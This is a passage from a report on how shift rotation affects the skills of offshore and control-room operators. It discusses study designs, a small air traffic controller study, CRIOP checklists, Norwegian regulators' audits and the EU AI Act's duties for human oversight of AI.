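The formula treats every handover as independent, but some operators are more careful than others. The intra-operator correlation measures how alike one person's handovers are, from 0 (no more alike than handovers by different people) to 1 (all the same). With 20 handovers per operator and an assumed correlation of 0.05, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05, or 1.95. Each group then needs about 840 handovers, from 42 operators.

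Checking more handovers from the same operators helps less and less. With 100 handovers from each operator, a group still needs 26 operators, or about 2,600 handovers in total. With fewer than 22 operators per group, no number of handovers is enough.

The gas plant has only six operators, so it can't run such a comparison alone. It could instead compare the same six people before and after the change, which cancels out lasting differences between them. If the format helps everyone about equally, the plant would need about 410 handovers in each period, or nearly seven months at two a day. But as in the colonoscopy study, something else that changed between the periods, such as the alarm list, could also explain the result.

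### Testing five air traffic controllers

A small Dutch study shows how hard it is to measure skill loss in practice. *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling* (ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone, 2022) reports testing five military air traffic controllers twice in a simulator. Two were recently licensed, two were instructors and one was a student. The tests were separated by a planned gap of two to four months without simulator practice.

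Each test began with busy traffic. Then the instrument landing system failed, and the controller had to guide an aircraft in by radar, which controllers seldom do. An instructor scored each test, and an eye tracker recorded which aircraft labels the controller looked at. Anyone who scored below 6 out of 10 in the first test had to train back up to standard before the gap began.

The average score across all the skills was 7.0 in both tests. Scores for busy traffic fell from 6.8 to 6.2, while those for the radar approach rose from 7.4 to 7.6. The researchers call the differences not significant, but they ran no statistical tests because the group was so small.

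One of the instructors, whom the researchers classed as a novice controller, scored 7 for busy traffic in the first test, after 18 months without handling any. The same controller scored 5 in the second test, despite three extra training sessions and a gap of only three and a half months. If skill decay had caused the drop, the score should have been lower after the longer gap. The controller had slept less than usual the night before the second test, which may be a better explanation.

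The other measures were inconclusive. This controller gave 31 radio instructions to bring the aircraft in, compared with an average of 16, yet scored 7 for the radar approach. The share of aircraft that the controller looked at fell from 43 to 35 per cent, but the eye tracker worked for only 65 per cent of the second test, compared with 90 per cent of the first, so missing data may explain some of the fall.

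From these results, ten Hove and colleagues conclude that licensed and expert controllers should keep their skills for at least four months. The evidence for this is very weak. The two licensed controllers kept handling live traffic between the tests, so they had no real break, and there was only one expert.

### A study that could isolate rotation

A better study would compare operators on the 2-4 rota with operators on a five-shift roster who run similar plants on land. Everyone would take two simulator tests 33 days apart. The rotating operators would take the first on the tenth day of a tour, when they are in practice but not yet at their most tired, and the second on the first day of their next tour. The land operators would keep working between the tests. If only the rotating operators did worse on the second test, the likely causes would be the absence and the journey back.

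The design also has to deal with other explanations:

| Other explanation | How the study deals with it |
|---|---|
| Fatigue | Researchers draw lots to decide who takes the return test straight after the journey and who takes it after a night's sleep. Everyone records their sleep and takes an alertness test. |
| Experience | Researchers compare each operator with her own earlier result, and recruit groups with similar years of service and similar practice gaps. |
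| Changes in the system | Both tests use the same saved version of the software. After an ordinary handover, operators also face a fault on the current version. |
| Learning from the test | Both groups take the same number of tests, with scenarios of equal difficulty in random order. |

The extra fault on the current version helps distinguish lost skill from a missed change to the system. An operator who can handle a fault on the saved version but not one on the current version has kept her skill but missed a change, so she needs a better briefing rather than more practice.

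The study would need 64 operators in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the two groups' changes. Each group would take all the operators from about 11 posts on the 2-4 rota, so several companies would have to take part. A third group could alternate between a platform and a remote room, an arrangement that no study described here has tested.

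The comparison would still have a weakness, because people who choose offshore work may differ from those who stay on land. Assigning people to rotas at random would solve this, but few operators would accept it, because the rota affects how often they see their families. A company that is changing its rota anyway could have crews switch in random order, a few months apart, and compare those that have switched with those still waiting.

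### Checking the plan with CRIOP

A company can look for weaknesses before it has any results. In CRIOP, the control-room method published by SINTEF, a group that includes operators, designers and managers goes through checklists, marking each point yes, no or not applicable and naming someone to deal with it. The group then works through one to three accident scenarios in about a day, considering at each step what the operator would notice, understand and expect.

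The checklists for job organisation (J) and training (T) in the 2025 edition include several points that matter for rotating operators:

| Point | What the group checks |
|---|---|
| J1.2 | Whether responsibilities are clear, complete and free of overlap, including in remote work |
| J1.5.1 | Whether operators alternate between the control room and the field |
| J2.3 | Whether there are clear procedures for handover between shifts and between different kinds of staff |
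| T1.4.6 | Whether teams on land and offshore train together in transferring responsibility |
| T2 | Whether the company updates training when it changes the system, even for small software updates |
| T4.1 | Whether operators can practise emergencies they seldom meet |
| T5.3 | Whether retraining takes place at regular intervals |

According to CRIOP's notes on J1.5.1, alternating between the control room and the field reduces boredom, teaches operators the layout of the plant and, with proper training, improves cooperation between units. The notes don't cover the long practice gaps that alternating full tours can create.

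T5.3 comes closest to addressing rotation. According to its notes, operators need time after a free period to "get the picture" of the process again, and production may be more vulnerable when a new shift takes over. The notes don't specify how long that takes or how often to retrain. Neither checklist limits how long an operator may go without practising a rare task.

An appendix by Barry Kirwan, a human-factors specialist, adds 50 questions about working with AI, adapted from aviation research. The most relevant is whether training keeps critical skills from fading, either by switching the AI off from time to time or through simulator exercises without it. Others cover whether simulations have tested an unexpected AI shutdown, whether operators have practised spotting strange outputs, whether enough staff are available to carry on without the AI, and whether at least one display shows the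 state of the system from data the AI has not filtered. None of the 50 covers an update that arrives while an operator is on leave, so a company with rotating crews should add one.

A tick on a checklist shows that a handover procedure exists, but not that tired operators follow it at crew change. The scenarios can go further than the checklist. One worked example closely resembles Piper Alpha, with an oil pump in place of the condensate pump and the same poor communication between shifts. The gas plant could write one in which an instrument fails on an operator's first night back, two weeks after the AI agent was updated.

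A CRIOP review can also go out of date. In its 2026 audit of Aker BP's Yggdrasil development, Havtil found that a 2024 review had barely covered the new digital tools. That review identified the need for another, which Aker BP planned to carry out once the platforms were running. But the company's *Demonstrated the Future of Oil and Gas Operations* promises AI agents for maintenance and planning from the first day. Operators may already be working around a problem by the time the new review reveals it.

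CRIOP is one of several methods a company could use. In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues compared four other methods in workshops on driverless trucks, an automated longwall mine and a remotely operated coal plant. Each workshop had eight or nine industry participants, who tried all four methods in a day.

In SAfER, the method with the highest overall rating, people imagine how a colleague might respond to a situation, for example by following the procedure, copying someone else or guessing. This suits rotation well, because an operator just back from leave may be more inclined to copy or guess. But no single method was enough for all three settings. Participants also gave their opinions after little more than an hour with each method, and their ratings don't measure how many real hazards each one found.

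### What Norwegian audits have found

Regulators' audits bring in outsiders, but they look for breaches of the rules and rarely measure how well operators perform.

In November 2023, Havtil audited drilling and well operations at Equinor's Statfjord B platform, which use a model called integrated operations to link staff offshore and on land. The regulator's summary, reprinted in Gulf Oil and Gas' *Equinor* (2024), lists four breaches of the regulations, concerning arrangements for monitoring and control between platform and land, responsibilities and authority, competence management, and continuous improvement. Unclear responsibility is a known danger when control passes between control rooms, but the summary doesn't link any of the breaches to a rota or to lost practice.

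Another inspection covered alarms, workload and working hours at an Equinor control room. EnergyWatch gives the finding in its title, *Staff without adequate expertise operated Equinor control room unsupervised*. This is a serious staffing failure, but it would count against a rota only if the staff had lost skills they once had, and they may never have finished their training.

The fullest account is Havtil's *Tilsyn med Valemon* (2026), a report on its March 2026 audit of the onshore control room at Sandsli. The platform has a crew for two weeks in six, as Statoil planned, but the control room now also monitors the 11 turbines of the Hywind Tampen floating wind farm. Operators work with two very different systems, each with its own displays and alarms, and Equinor had not determined the total number of alarms they face.

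Havtil found five non-conformities, several of which would make it harder for a returning operator to catch up. Alarm texts had mixed Norwegian and English since production began in 2015, although Equinor's standard required Norwegian. More alarms stayed active for long periods than Equinor allowed. The screens still showed connections to Heimdal, a neighbouring platform that no longer exists, and overrides of Heimdal-related safety functions had been active since 2023. Another safety function, on the water-injection system, had been off for several years. An operator used to seeing old overrides could easily overlook a new one.

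Some staff who support Valemon said it was harder to visit than other installations. This is a warning for any company that relies on visits to maintain local knowledge, although the report does not say whether any of these staff were control-room operators.

The only criticism involving a rota is about accident risk on the platform. Equinor's 2014 risk analysis assumed that everyone on board worked the 2-4 rota, and it did not describe the risk to the teams of five who flew in from the nearby Kvitebjørn platform for short jobs. Handovers, refresher training and the control-room operators' rota were not among the audit's listed topics, so the lack of findings on them does not show that they work well.

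### What EU law asks of people who oversee AI

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, developers must design systems classed as high-risk so that overseers can understand a system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret the output correctly, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

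Neither article sets a minimum amount of recent practice, so a company and an inspector could reasonably disagree about whether an operator who passed a course three years ago is competent. Simulator test results would be much better evidence than a certificate.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to *The EU AI Act*, a guide from the Norwegian law firm BAHR, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for those under product-safety law. The amendment did not change which activities count as high-risk.

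The sensitive uses include AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of gas or electricity. The imaginary plant's agent probably isn't one of these, because it only drafts maintenance plans for a person to approve. That could change if the company let it control a safety system.

Norway is outside the EU, so the Act applies there only through the European Economic Area agreement and Norwegian law. But Havtil has told companies in writing that its existing safety regulations apply to AI as they do to any other technology. An offshore company therefore can't wait until December 2027 to check that the people supervising its AI are competent.
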